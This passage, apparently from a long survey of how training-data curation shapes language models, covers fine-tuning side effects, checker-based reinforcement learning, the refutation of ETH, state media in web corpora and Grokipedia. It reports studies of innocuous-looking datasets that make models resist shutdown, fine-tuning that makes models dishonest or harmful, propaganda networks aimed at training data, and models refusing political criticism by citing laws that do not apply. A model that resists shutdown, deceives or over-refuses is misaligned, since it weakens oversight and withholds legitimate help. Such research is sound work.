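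Both models did move away from the original's political answers, but in much the same way. They expressed more support for gun rights, a conservative position, and for abortion, a liberal one. The training may have taught them to state opinions, which the original usually declined to do. It may also have damaged them. When Terry asked the coastal model to explain its rating on abortion, one reply was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The experiment is better evidence that narrow training can disturb unrelated answers than that a taste in sport comes with a political outlook.

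Models sometimes pick up a corpus's style more than its beliefs. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on old geocentric astronomy texts, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe. In one model, premodern ways of explaining things rose from about 31 to 65 percent of answers, while geocentric answers rose only from about 8 percent to 14–16 percent. In another, geocentric answers were rare before the training and became slightly rarer.

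Ye and colleagues tested how well people could foresee these effects. They used automated searches to find 6,575 training sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way, such as making it resist being shut down. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of 64 sets picked out an effect correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading AI model was correct 86 percent of the time.

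The team looked for surprising cases, so the total doesn't show how common they are in ordinary training data. But at least one has occurred by accident. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, made only after it released Claude Opus 4.7, that a set of examples meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest.

All this makes it much harder to judge how precise a curator can be. The documents about good AI behaviour had fairly limited effects: they barely changed the base models' general personality scores, and average performance on standard tests fell by 2 to 4 points after post-training. The documents about animals also increased compassion towards people, whom they never mentioned, though few curators would object to that. Fine-tuning on a small, uniform set of examples seems riskier, perhaps because one type of writer could so easily have written them all.

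Good values learned from the corpus did not protect models against later fine-tuning on harmful advice. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about sport, and all four began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One model had learned from good examples before it was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. It recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

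### Who controls post-training

Post-training can undo values a model learned from a corpus, much as family and friends can undo what a school taught, but the same developer usually controls both stages. Unlike an education ministry, which cannot call its graduates back and teach them again, a developer can respond if helpfulness training weakens a value from midtraining. It can add examples that reinforce the value, change the order of the stages, or decide that the value was not worth keeping.

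Some of these values are not very durable, which makes control of the corpus alone less valuable but does not by itself make the developer's control weak. Someone who could choose the pretraining text but had no say in later training would be in a position more like the ministry's, and the trading experiment suggests that 164 examples from someone else could defeat their efforts.

Developers also bring in outside influences, sometimes unintentionally. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three commercial models write compassion documents from identical instructions, then trained other models on them. Models trained on documents by Google's Gemini scored 47 percent, compared with 38 percent for Anthropic's Claude and 37 percent for xAI's Grok. A model can also pass on its opinions through text that contains none. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer sets of 5,000 questions in subjects such as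 mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models' political preferences shifted towards those of the models that wrote the answers. Rewards from automatic checkers are another kind of outside influence.

Developers of open models have less control, because other companies routinely post-train those models further. Only the developer of a closed commercial model controls its later training, and outsiders seldom know how the developer uses that control. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who had shown how few documents are needed to instil a value, call for developers to disclose such interventions and to involve more than one group in deciding which values to teach.

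## Learning from proof checkers, tests and games

In most post-training, the developer writes, buys or approves the answers that a model learns from. In reinforcement learning with a checker, the developer instead supplies a problem, and software checks the model's answer by running a program, verifying a proof or applying the rules of a game. The result can contradict the whole training corpus. This is the strongest objection to premise 3, that a model's curator chose almost all of its sources.

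### How a checker changes a model

As in the experiments on political preferences, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training favours those that score above average. Here the checker scores each attempt, for instance 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125, so training makes the successful attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.875, and each failed one less likely, with a weight of 0.125.

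Suppose most programs in a corpus wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year. After pretraining on this corpus, a model will usually repeat the mistake. If the checker tests the model's programs on dates in early 1900, those with the mistake fail and the few without it pass. Over many rounds of training, the correct version, though rare at first, replaces the wrong one.

Some checkers are more independent of their makers than others. A person has to write the tests for a program, and if that person wrongly thinks 1900 was a leap year, the tests will reward a program that makes the same mistake. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, leaves much less room for such errors. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, and a developer could not change those rules for one theorem without affecting all the others.

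Training changes nothing when every attempt gets the same score, as with the model that always gave the Republican answer, so a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1 percent chance of solving it in a batch of eight. A model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing a particular 20-token program. A language model therefore has to train on a corpus before it can learn anything from a checker.

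### Go without human games

A program that plays a board game doesn't need a corpus, because even random moves eventually produce a winner. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It had first learned from human games to predict moves and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random parameters and the rules.

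Before each move, AlphaGo Zero used its neural network to guide 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, then chose a move that the simulations favoured. The rules of the game determined the winner. Training brought the network's suggested moves closer to those the simulations had favoured, and its estimates of who was ahead closer to the actual result. The improved network then guided better simulations.

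After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. That score exaggerates the benefit of leaving out human games, because the two programs also differed in design. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it had nearly the same design, but it had started from human games and used some hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 to 11.

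The team also trained a copy of the network only to predict human experts' moves. That copy predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard corner openings and later favored variations that human players had not known. Its training used no Go manuals, so no selection of them could have influenced it.

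Go is an unusually convenient subject because its rules are complete, every game has a definite result, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Even so, DeepMind decided that the program would learn Go and that only winning counted.

### The argument for learning from experience

David Silver, who led that project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will come to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Developers are running out of good human text, they write, and text cannot contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

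They also argue that a model trained to imitate human reasoning will inherit its mistakes. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. To replace such a theory, a system has to make predictions, act on them and observe what happens. The vintage models cannot do this because their developers trained them on old text and a modern judge's ratings.

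Silver and Sutton distinguish ratings from what they call grounded rewards. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what experts already believe, whereas someone who bakes the cake and reports how it tastes can reward a recipe that every expert would have rejected. They propose using measurements such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam results as grounded rewards.

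Some of these measurements depend more on human decisions than others. An exam score, unlike a patient's heart rate, depends on which answers an exam board decides are right. If a ministry wrote the history exam, a model rewarded for students' results would learn to teach the ministry's version of history. Silver and Sutton also expect people to select and combine the measurements, which gives those people considerable influence over what the model learns.

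The published figures do not yet support their forecast. Olmo 3 still learned from trillions of tokens of text before it practised on any problem that had a checker.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems refuted an assumption that a large mathematical literature relied on. The assumption concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle with a row of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to determine whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. With n switches there are 2^n settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all.

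Cleverer methods need fewer steps. The best known in August 2026 took about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. For 100 switches, that means about 4 × 10^11 steps instead of 10^30. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit to such improvements, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where c is a fixed number greater than zero. The record method corresponds to a c of about 0.39. Researchers might lower that to 0.3 or 0.1, but if ETH is true, they cannot keep lowering it towards zero.

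Researchers then proved that if ETH is true, many other problems are hard too. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives several examples, including finding k points in a network that are all connected to one another.

They knew that ETH was unproved. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in a stronger version of it, but that a disproof was unlikely in the near future. Much of the confidence in such conjectures came from many failed attempts to refute them. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch says of two similar conjectures that such failures are worth noting but are "not mathematical evidence". A model that reproduced the prevailing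 opinion in this literature would have advised against looking for a much faster method.

On October 26, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that refutes ETH. Anthropic released its own refutation separately. Apart from a factor that matters little here, OpenAI's algorithm needs at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

steps, where C is a constant. To refute ETH, the multiplier of n in the exponent has to fall towards zero as n grows, and it does, although extremely slowly. With C set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66 when n is 2^100, 0.13 when n is 2^10,000, and 0.02 when n is 2^1,000,000. Whatever value of c someone proposes, the multiplier eventually drops below it. Both companies checked their results in Lean. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes ETH.

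The algorithm is useless in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculates how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm stops trying every setting of the switches. For the version with the best bound, the puzzle needs at least 2^131071 variables or clauses (the switches and rules), a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle, so nobody could have discovered by timing real programs that ETH was false, and the models had to find the answer by reasoning.

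### How far the models departed from their corpus

The refutation shows that a model can reach a conclusion that contradicts what most writers on the subject assumed. Some writers had already doubted ETH, but this algorithm was not in the literature, so the model did more than report a minority view.

However, the corpus did not rule out the conclusion. Researchers had called ETH a hypothesis, defined exactly what would refute it, and published the best attempts so far. A government's account of a harvest would probably include none of this. We therefore learn more from this case about a corpus whose writers were mistaken than about one whose curator wanted to deceive.

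Even so, a curator would have struggled to protect ETH, a conjecture about logic puzzles. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) lists 92 references. Some are about satisfiability, but others are about the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. A citation doesn't prove that the algorithm depends on octonions, but a censor defending ETH would hardly have thought to remove a survey of them.

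### Training with a checker and checking afterwards

A checker can shape a model during training, help it while it works on a problem, or confirm a finished proof. Only the first use changes the model's parameters. The second gives the model information for the task at hand, much as retrieval does, and the third only helps people decide whether to believe the result.

Lean's only documented role in the ETH result is confirming it. Anthropic reports that an internal research model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input, and that the result has a Lean proof. Its statement gives no details of how it trained the model or whether the model used Lean during the search. OpenAI gives more detail about its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, where the formal check came after the discovery. As quoted by Willison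 (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the company said that its agents found the solution after about 88 hours, and that another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

Both companies probably trained these models with automated checkers, since even developers of open models routinely do so. But the ETH case alone cannot show that this training made the difference. If the training did make the difference, premise 3 is false for this kind of question. If pretraining was enough, the corpus contained what a model needed to overturn the corpus's own consensus. That counts against premise 1, that resistance always requires something the curator did not choose. Either way, the argument for stronger control has a problem, at least in mathematics.

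Lean also let people rely on a result before they understood it. According to the page for Anthropic's paper, people understand "some parts" of it. Impagliazzo could not read the first version that OpenAI sent, according to 许 (2026) in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, an article in China Science Daily. But within days, the researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. So a model, and then people who read its work, can correct a mistaken human consensus.

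### Does this training add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether training with a checker teaches a model anything new or only makes it produce more reliably what it could already produce occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded, and varied k.

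The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 15.5 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92 percent chance of solving the second (1 − 0.99^256), while the trained model can solve only the first. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models more efficient at finding solutions the base models could already reach, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training on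 a stronger model's worked answers, by contrast, could extend that range.

Wen and colleagues (2025) objected, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, that a base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning. When they also required another model to judge the reasoning correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent competition problems, even with up to 1,024 attempts. The objection is a good one for mathematics, where the answer may be a short number, but it is weaker for programming, where Yue and colleagues found the same pattern, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

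Longer training may also matter. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on many kinds of tasks. On some logic puzzles, the original model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained model nearly always succeeded. But on some mathematics tests, the trained model again solved only as many problems as the original, or fewer, when both had many attempts. The results seem to depend on how much a model already knows about a task.

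Two later experiments controlled what the model knew. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented ways of changing a string of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in a row. The model could afterwards apply more than two in a row, which it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct answers did not have this effect. Combining old skills in a new way is a real gain, though the model had to learn the separate skills first.

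Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) varied the pretraining text in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They found that reinforcement learning added abilities when the problems were slightly too hard for the model but not out of reach. It could extend a skill to another kind of setting if that setting made up about 1 percent of the pretraining text, but not if it was almost absent. A curator could therefore limit what a model later learns from a checker by removing a subject entirely, but making it rare might not be enough.

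An improvement after this training does not always come from the checker's feedback either. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model at random, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. The random rewards seem to have strengthened useful habits from pretraining, such as reasoning in computer code. They did little for models from other families. A developer therefore cannot assume from a higher score that the model has learned something from outside the corpus.

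All these experiments used much smaller models than the ones that refuted ETH. To find out which explanation fits that result, Anthropic would have to give the base version of its research model the same problem and at least as much computing.

Even on Yue and colleagues' interpretation, a checker can weaken a curator's control. The correct rule about 1900 was already in the corpus, but it was so rare that the model seldom used it. Training with a checker made that rule the model's usual answer, and the only information it added was which attempts had passed. A curator who wants to suppress a fact is therefore safer removing it completely than outnumbering it with false statements.

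### Questions without a checker

Lean can check a proof about prime numbers but not a claim that a government caused a famine. Historians work from records that may be forged, biased or incomplete, and no procedure settles every dispute among them. On ethical questions, people disagree about what would count as success. For both historical and ethical questions, developers usually rely on ratings by people or other models.

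Developers can use measurements to score some answers that a proof checker can't. For example, a model could estimate past harvests from satellite images and be scored against grain prices or the weight of grain that mills recorded. But a government that falsifies its harvest figures may falsify those records too, and the training would then reward the model for agreeing with the government. Laboratory measurements are harder to falsify, especially if laboratories in several countries can repeat them.

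Someone also has to translate a question into a form the checker can use, and the checker will accept a valid proof even if the translation is wrong. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's October 6 release, which covered 372 open problems. About 42 percent of the results came with complete Lean proofs, but when the paper was written, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For ETH, Szeider compared OpenAI's formal statement with the original problem and found that the formal statement was correct.

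The developer also chooses the tasks. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems for that release, so the model solved roughly 9 percent of them. A company could use automated checkers to train a model on mathematics and programming without ever giving it a problem about a famine. The model's account of the famine would still come from the corpus and the rest of post-training, although practice at reasoning might help it combine clues that a filter had missed.

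## How much of a corpus its curator controls

The officials who compiled the Church's index of prohibited books could read a book before they banned it, but nobody can read the trillions of words in a modern corpus. A developer knows the rules that let text in but has seen very little of the text. Misdated volumes got past those rules by accident in the vintage models' training data. Other text gets past them because a government has made it plentiful and free, and that government then curates part of the corpus without having anything to do with the model.

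### Scripted news in an open corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traced the influence of state media control from Chinese newspapers to commercial chatbots in six linked studies. The researchers began with two collections of news that the Chinese state had certainly shaped: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, some of them in commercial newspapers, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

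The team compared these articles with nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl. It counted two documents as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences to make a reader suspect copying. More than 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. The share was 3 to 24 percent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, depending on the name or term, and close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather.

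A developer who read 1,000 random Chinese documents from this corpus would come across about 16 of these matches and would probably take them for ordinary news. Blocking every known government and news site would remove only 12 percent of the matching documents, leaving about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million.

Waight and colleagues also report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That figure compares copied wording from anywhere on the web with the pages of a single website. When they searched for wording copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1. This is the fairer comparison, and the ratio is still large.

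The scripts also make a web corpus less varied than it seems. If 500 newspapers print the same script, a filter that counts websites will count 500 sources when there is only one.

The corpora behind commercial models are secret, so in the second study the researchers looked for traces in the models' output. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced a near copy of the rest. GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus produced near copies for between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The models had therefore very probably seen this wording in training. The test doesn't show where they saw it, and an article that quotes a slogan to criticise it would leave the same trace.

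### What 6,400 articles did to an open model

Finding the text in a corpus does not establish that it changes a model's answers, so the researchers tested this on Llama 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or random web pages without state-coordinated text. They then gave each version the same post-training in English.

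For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o judged whether each retrained version's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. When questioned in Chinese, the version retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the extra text made no difference.

After training on 64,000 documents, the versions gave different answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" The version trained on random web pages said yes, as the original model had. The version trained on unscripted state news called China a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system. The version trained on scripted news called it a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy", which is close to what the new politics textbooks taught Chinese pupils.

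All three sets of documents, even the random web pages, made the model more favourable to the government, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general and the rest from the scripts. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese.

The figure of 6,400 probably makes models look easier to influence than they are. The model was trained on the articles last, just before post-training, and its earlier training data contained almost no other Chinese. Late examples also had an outsized effect in the experiments on AI behaviour and on the invented trading world. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how closely their experiment resembles commercial training, where state media would be mixed in with everything else.

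### The same question in two languages

If models draw more on Chinese text when they answer in Chinese, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, both translated into the same language so that the assistants could not tell which was which. They judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, no better than chance.

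The team then had a language model judge a larger set of answers, collected in the spring of 2024:

| Model | How often the Chinese answer was more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

In each company's pair of models, the larger one showed the bigger gap. A fifth study found the same pattern with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

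Scripted news is one possible explanation. Another is that people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English do. Censorship also removes much of the critical writing in Chinese. The sixth study therefore examined 37 countries where at least 70 percent of the speakers of the national language live in the country. Icelandic text about Iceland's government comes mostly from Iceland, whereas Spanish text about Spain's could come from twenty countries. If people's warmth toward their own country explained the result, Icelandic and Turkmen should both produce flattering answers.

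Models gave more favourable answers in the national language than in English mainly where the press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The researchers also asked about the United States and China in all these languages and did not find the same pattern, so the models were not simply more positive about everything in a language such as Turkmen.

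This is still a correlation across 37 countries, which differ in wealth and in how much they publish online as well as press freedom. It also doesn't distinguish what a state adds to the web from what it suppresses, though that may not matter much for a model, since both change the mix of text it learns from.

Laws can influence a model by another route. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests that the Oversight Board, an independent body set up by Meta, ran from Australia on ten commercial models. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism of targets in five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14 percent for targets in five freer countries. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning cited laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia, although nobody in Australia is subject to those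 laws. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so a developer can evidently avoid such refusals. Refusals on this scale seem more likely to come from post-training than from state newspapers.

The *Nature* paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and the commercial models it tested had gone out of use by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated the main studies on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, reports that GPT-5.5 shows the same link with press freedom, now across 38 countries. Solomon Messing, one of the team, puts the correlation for current models at −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect linear relationship between less press freedom and more flattering answers. Every current model they tested still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than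 in English.

The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases, but they completed more of the ordinary Chinese phrases too. Larger models memorise more of everything, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that developers now include more state media. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages. Comparing its answers in the two languages would miss most of the influence, because both sets lean the same way.

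### Which newspapers stay in the corpus

Many governments besides China's publish news. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large open collection of web text used for pretraining, for state media websites worldwide and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. Their definition of state media includes public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, as well as outlets whose government controls what they publish.

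In English, state media of both kinds make up only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of pages. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of the state-media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025.

The last part of that rise came after publishers began telling AI companies' crawlers to keep out. Until mid-2024 the split was about 60 percent controlled to 40 percent independent. If the number of controlled pages had then stayed the same, independent pages would have had to fall by almost nine-tenths to produce a split of 93 to 7. Li and colleagues found that independent pages dropped several-fold while controlled ones changed much less. A public broadcaster may want payment or control over its work, while a government that wants to be heard has good reason to leave its articles open. So a developer who respects website owners' wishes, as the Apertus team does, ends up with a more one-sided collection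 of state media without choosing any of the articles.

The 93 percent figure depends partly on how outlets are labeled. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every earlier year, and the 2025 classification counts the American agency behind Voice of America as government-controlled, which earlier ones did not. With the 2022 labels, the figure still rises from 33 to 82 percent.

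In smaller languages, state media are a much larger part of what a model can read:

| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Part of that from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Roughly one Uyghur page in ten therefore comes from a controlled outlet (0.178 × 0.585). For Chinese, Li and colleagues put the share of state media at only 0.2 percent, compared with Waight and colleagues' 1.64 percent. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied wording on any website. Since 12 percent of 1.64 is about 0.2, the two counts are roughly compatible, although they come from different collections. The figures for other languages probably also miss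 text copied onto other websites.

State media can also influence a model's answers after training. Li and colleagues asked four models, in the languages of the countries involved, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and let them retrieve state-media articles before answering. The answers moved towards the claims of whichever country the articles came from. They differed most between languages when a model retrieved only one claimant's English-language articles, which governments write largely for foreigners. The answers became more consistent when the models retrieved articles from all the claimants' media at once.

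A rival government's articles thus served as an independent source. But the more consistent answers were not more accurate by the researchers' measure, which was agreement with Wikipedia. Agreement was lowest when the models read all sides. This measure favours Wikipedia by design, and the right answer for a disputed border is debatable. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and newer ones may weigh conflicting sources better.

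### A Latvian company filters Russian text

Some developers have tried to keep such material out. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, built an open 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, including Russian. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) explain how they filtered the Russian text for state propaganda, and believe that nobody had filtered a corpus this way before.

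There is reason to worry about deliberate interference with training data. In 2024 a French government agency exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian articles in many languages. Investigators later counted 3.6 million articles from the network in that year alone. Because few people read them, the investigators concluded that the network's main aim was apparently to get into AI training data. Waight and her co-authors have no evidence that governments tried to influence language models in the past, but if the investigators are right, at least one group with a political aim has started trying to.

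Tilde first removed websites on public and private blacklists, including outlets that the European Union has sanctioned. Bergmanis and colleagues describe this as a legal duty, not an editorial choice. The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so Tilde used software to sort the text into 200 topics by vocabulary, then deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

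They argue that Russian law has already curated this text. Publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, so the Russian web contains far less opposition than Russians may feel. A neutral filter would carry that imbalance into the model.

However, the method is blunt because it sorts documents by subject regardless of point of view, so it removes an émigré's essay against the war along with an official's speech for it. Bergmanis and colleagues concede that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums. The loss is tolerable because the model can still learn about the war from text in Polish, Ukrainian or English, languages with more open debate. A developer building a model mainly from Russian text would have no other material to replace what was removed.

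Nobody knows yet whether the filter worked. Bergmanis and colleagues did not test the model for political bias, because no suitable tests exist for most of its languages, and they warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda. Filters seem to remove knowledge more reliably than attitudes, which is some reason to doubt that this one worked. A model trained on little Russian text about the war might also base its answers in Russian on whatever the filter missed.

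### The plan to rewrite everything

A curator who cannot find all the unwanted text might instead replace the whole corpus. In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI made the chatbot Grok, announced a plan to have a new version of Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then to retrain the model on the result (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*). He also asked users of his social network X to send in "divisive facts", by which he meant true statements that people consider politically incorrect.

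In January, Fortune (2025) reported that Musk already believed AI training had used up the available human knowledge and would have to continue on synthetic text. He compared the process to a model writing an essay and then grading it.

Checking a rewritten corpus would be harder than producing it. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, rewriting a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would cost about 6 million dollars. But the corpus holds about 4.4 trillion words, so even one new error in every 10,000 words would leave about 440 million errors, and no staff could find them. A model that checks its own rewriting will tend to miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

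Scattered errors might do little harm, as with the inconsistent false documents in the biology experiments. A slant could do more because it pushes every document the same way. So a rewriter that often gets dates wrong would probably harm the next model less than one that describes a politician slightly too favorably in every article.

It is unclear whether xAI has trained any version of Grok on a rewritten corpus. The company did produce Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Musk offers as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers too liberal. Grokipedia opened on October 27, 2025 with about 885,000 articles, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, and had six million by the summer of 2026.

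Grokipedia, a small-scale test of the plan, began with other people's work. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, explains that Grok copied hundreds of thousands of articles from Wikipedia, whose licence allows this, and added material from elsewhere on the web. Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

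Adair, a journalism professor who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, looked himself up and found two articles. One merged his career with that of a baseball player of the same name. The other was about him and ran to 5,600 words, compared with 700 in Wikipedia's. It was labeled as fact-checked by Grok, but Adair found 32 errors, only seven of which were details that Grok seemed to have made up entirely. He found no errors in Wikipedia's article, though he thought it dwelt on trivial events and lacked any criticism of his work. He also credits Grok with finding obscure details and sometimes adding balance. This is only one biography, but few readers could have checked it so thoroughly.

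If all six million Grokipedia articles were as long as Adair's, they would total about 45 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3.

Its upkeep has been erratic too. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok accepts or rejects them. The Tow Center analysis in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) found that by February 2026 Grok was also making most of the suggestions. DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026) found no changes to any article after April 24, and 13,002 reader suggestions still waiting in August. The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* noted that xAI had not mentioned the halt. Updates resumed in late September. Musk has as much control over Grokipedia as anyone could, but nobody there seems to have exercised it during the five-month halt.

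Its articles may matter more to other companies, whose crawlers can collect them. Like state media, they are free and plentiful. Musk would then be curating a small part of those companies' corpora.

In August 2026, Musk told employees of SpaceX, his rocket company, which now develops Grok, that Grok would train on the "sum total" of the company's information. Hong (2026), in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*, reports that he called the employees the AI's parents because it would inherit their ideas and beliefs. SpaceX has not explained which documents it will use. If they include engineers' notes and messages, Musk's company would own the text, but thousands of people would have written it, with opinions he didn't choose.

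### Models trained only on generated text

Small models have already learned from corpora that contain no human writing. In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large collection of short stories in words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained only on these stories, could then write fluent stories. In late 2025 the French company Pleias released a more general model with 321 million parameters, trained only on synthetic text.

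The curator of a synthetic corpus orders every document in it, but a model writes the documents and fills in everything the order did not specify. Eldan and Li chose the vocabulary and required each story to include a few randomly chosen words for variety. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied the families, quarrels and happy endings, which they had learned from the web. Pleias based its text largely on about 50,000 Wikipedia articles, so Wikipedia's volunteers had chosen most of the facts.

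A curator could try to avoid this by first training the writing model on approved text. But that model would also need billions of words, which people or another model would have to write. The chain always leads back to a large body of text by people whom no single curator directed. Even the makers of TypewriterLM, who came close to avoiding this dependence, needed a modern model to get started.

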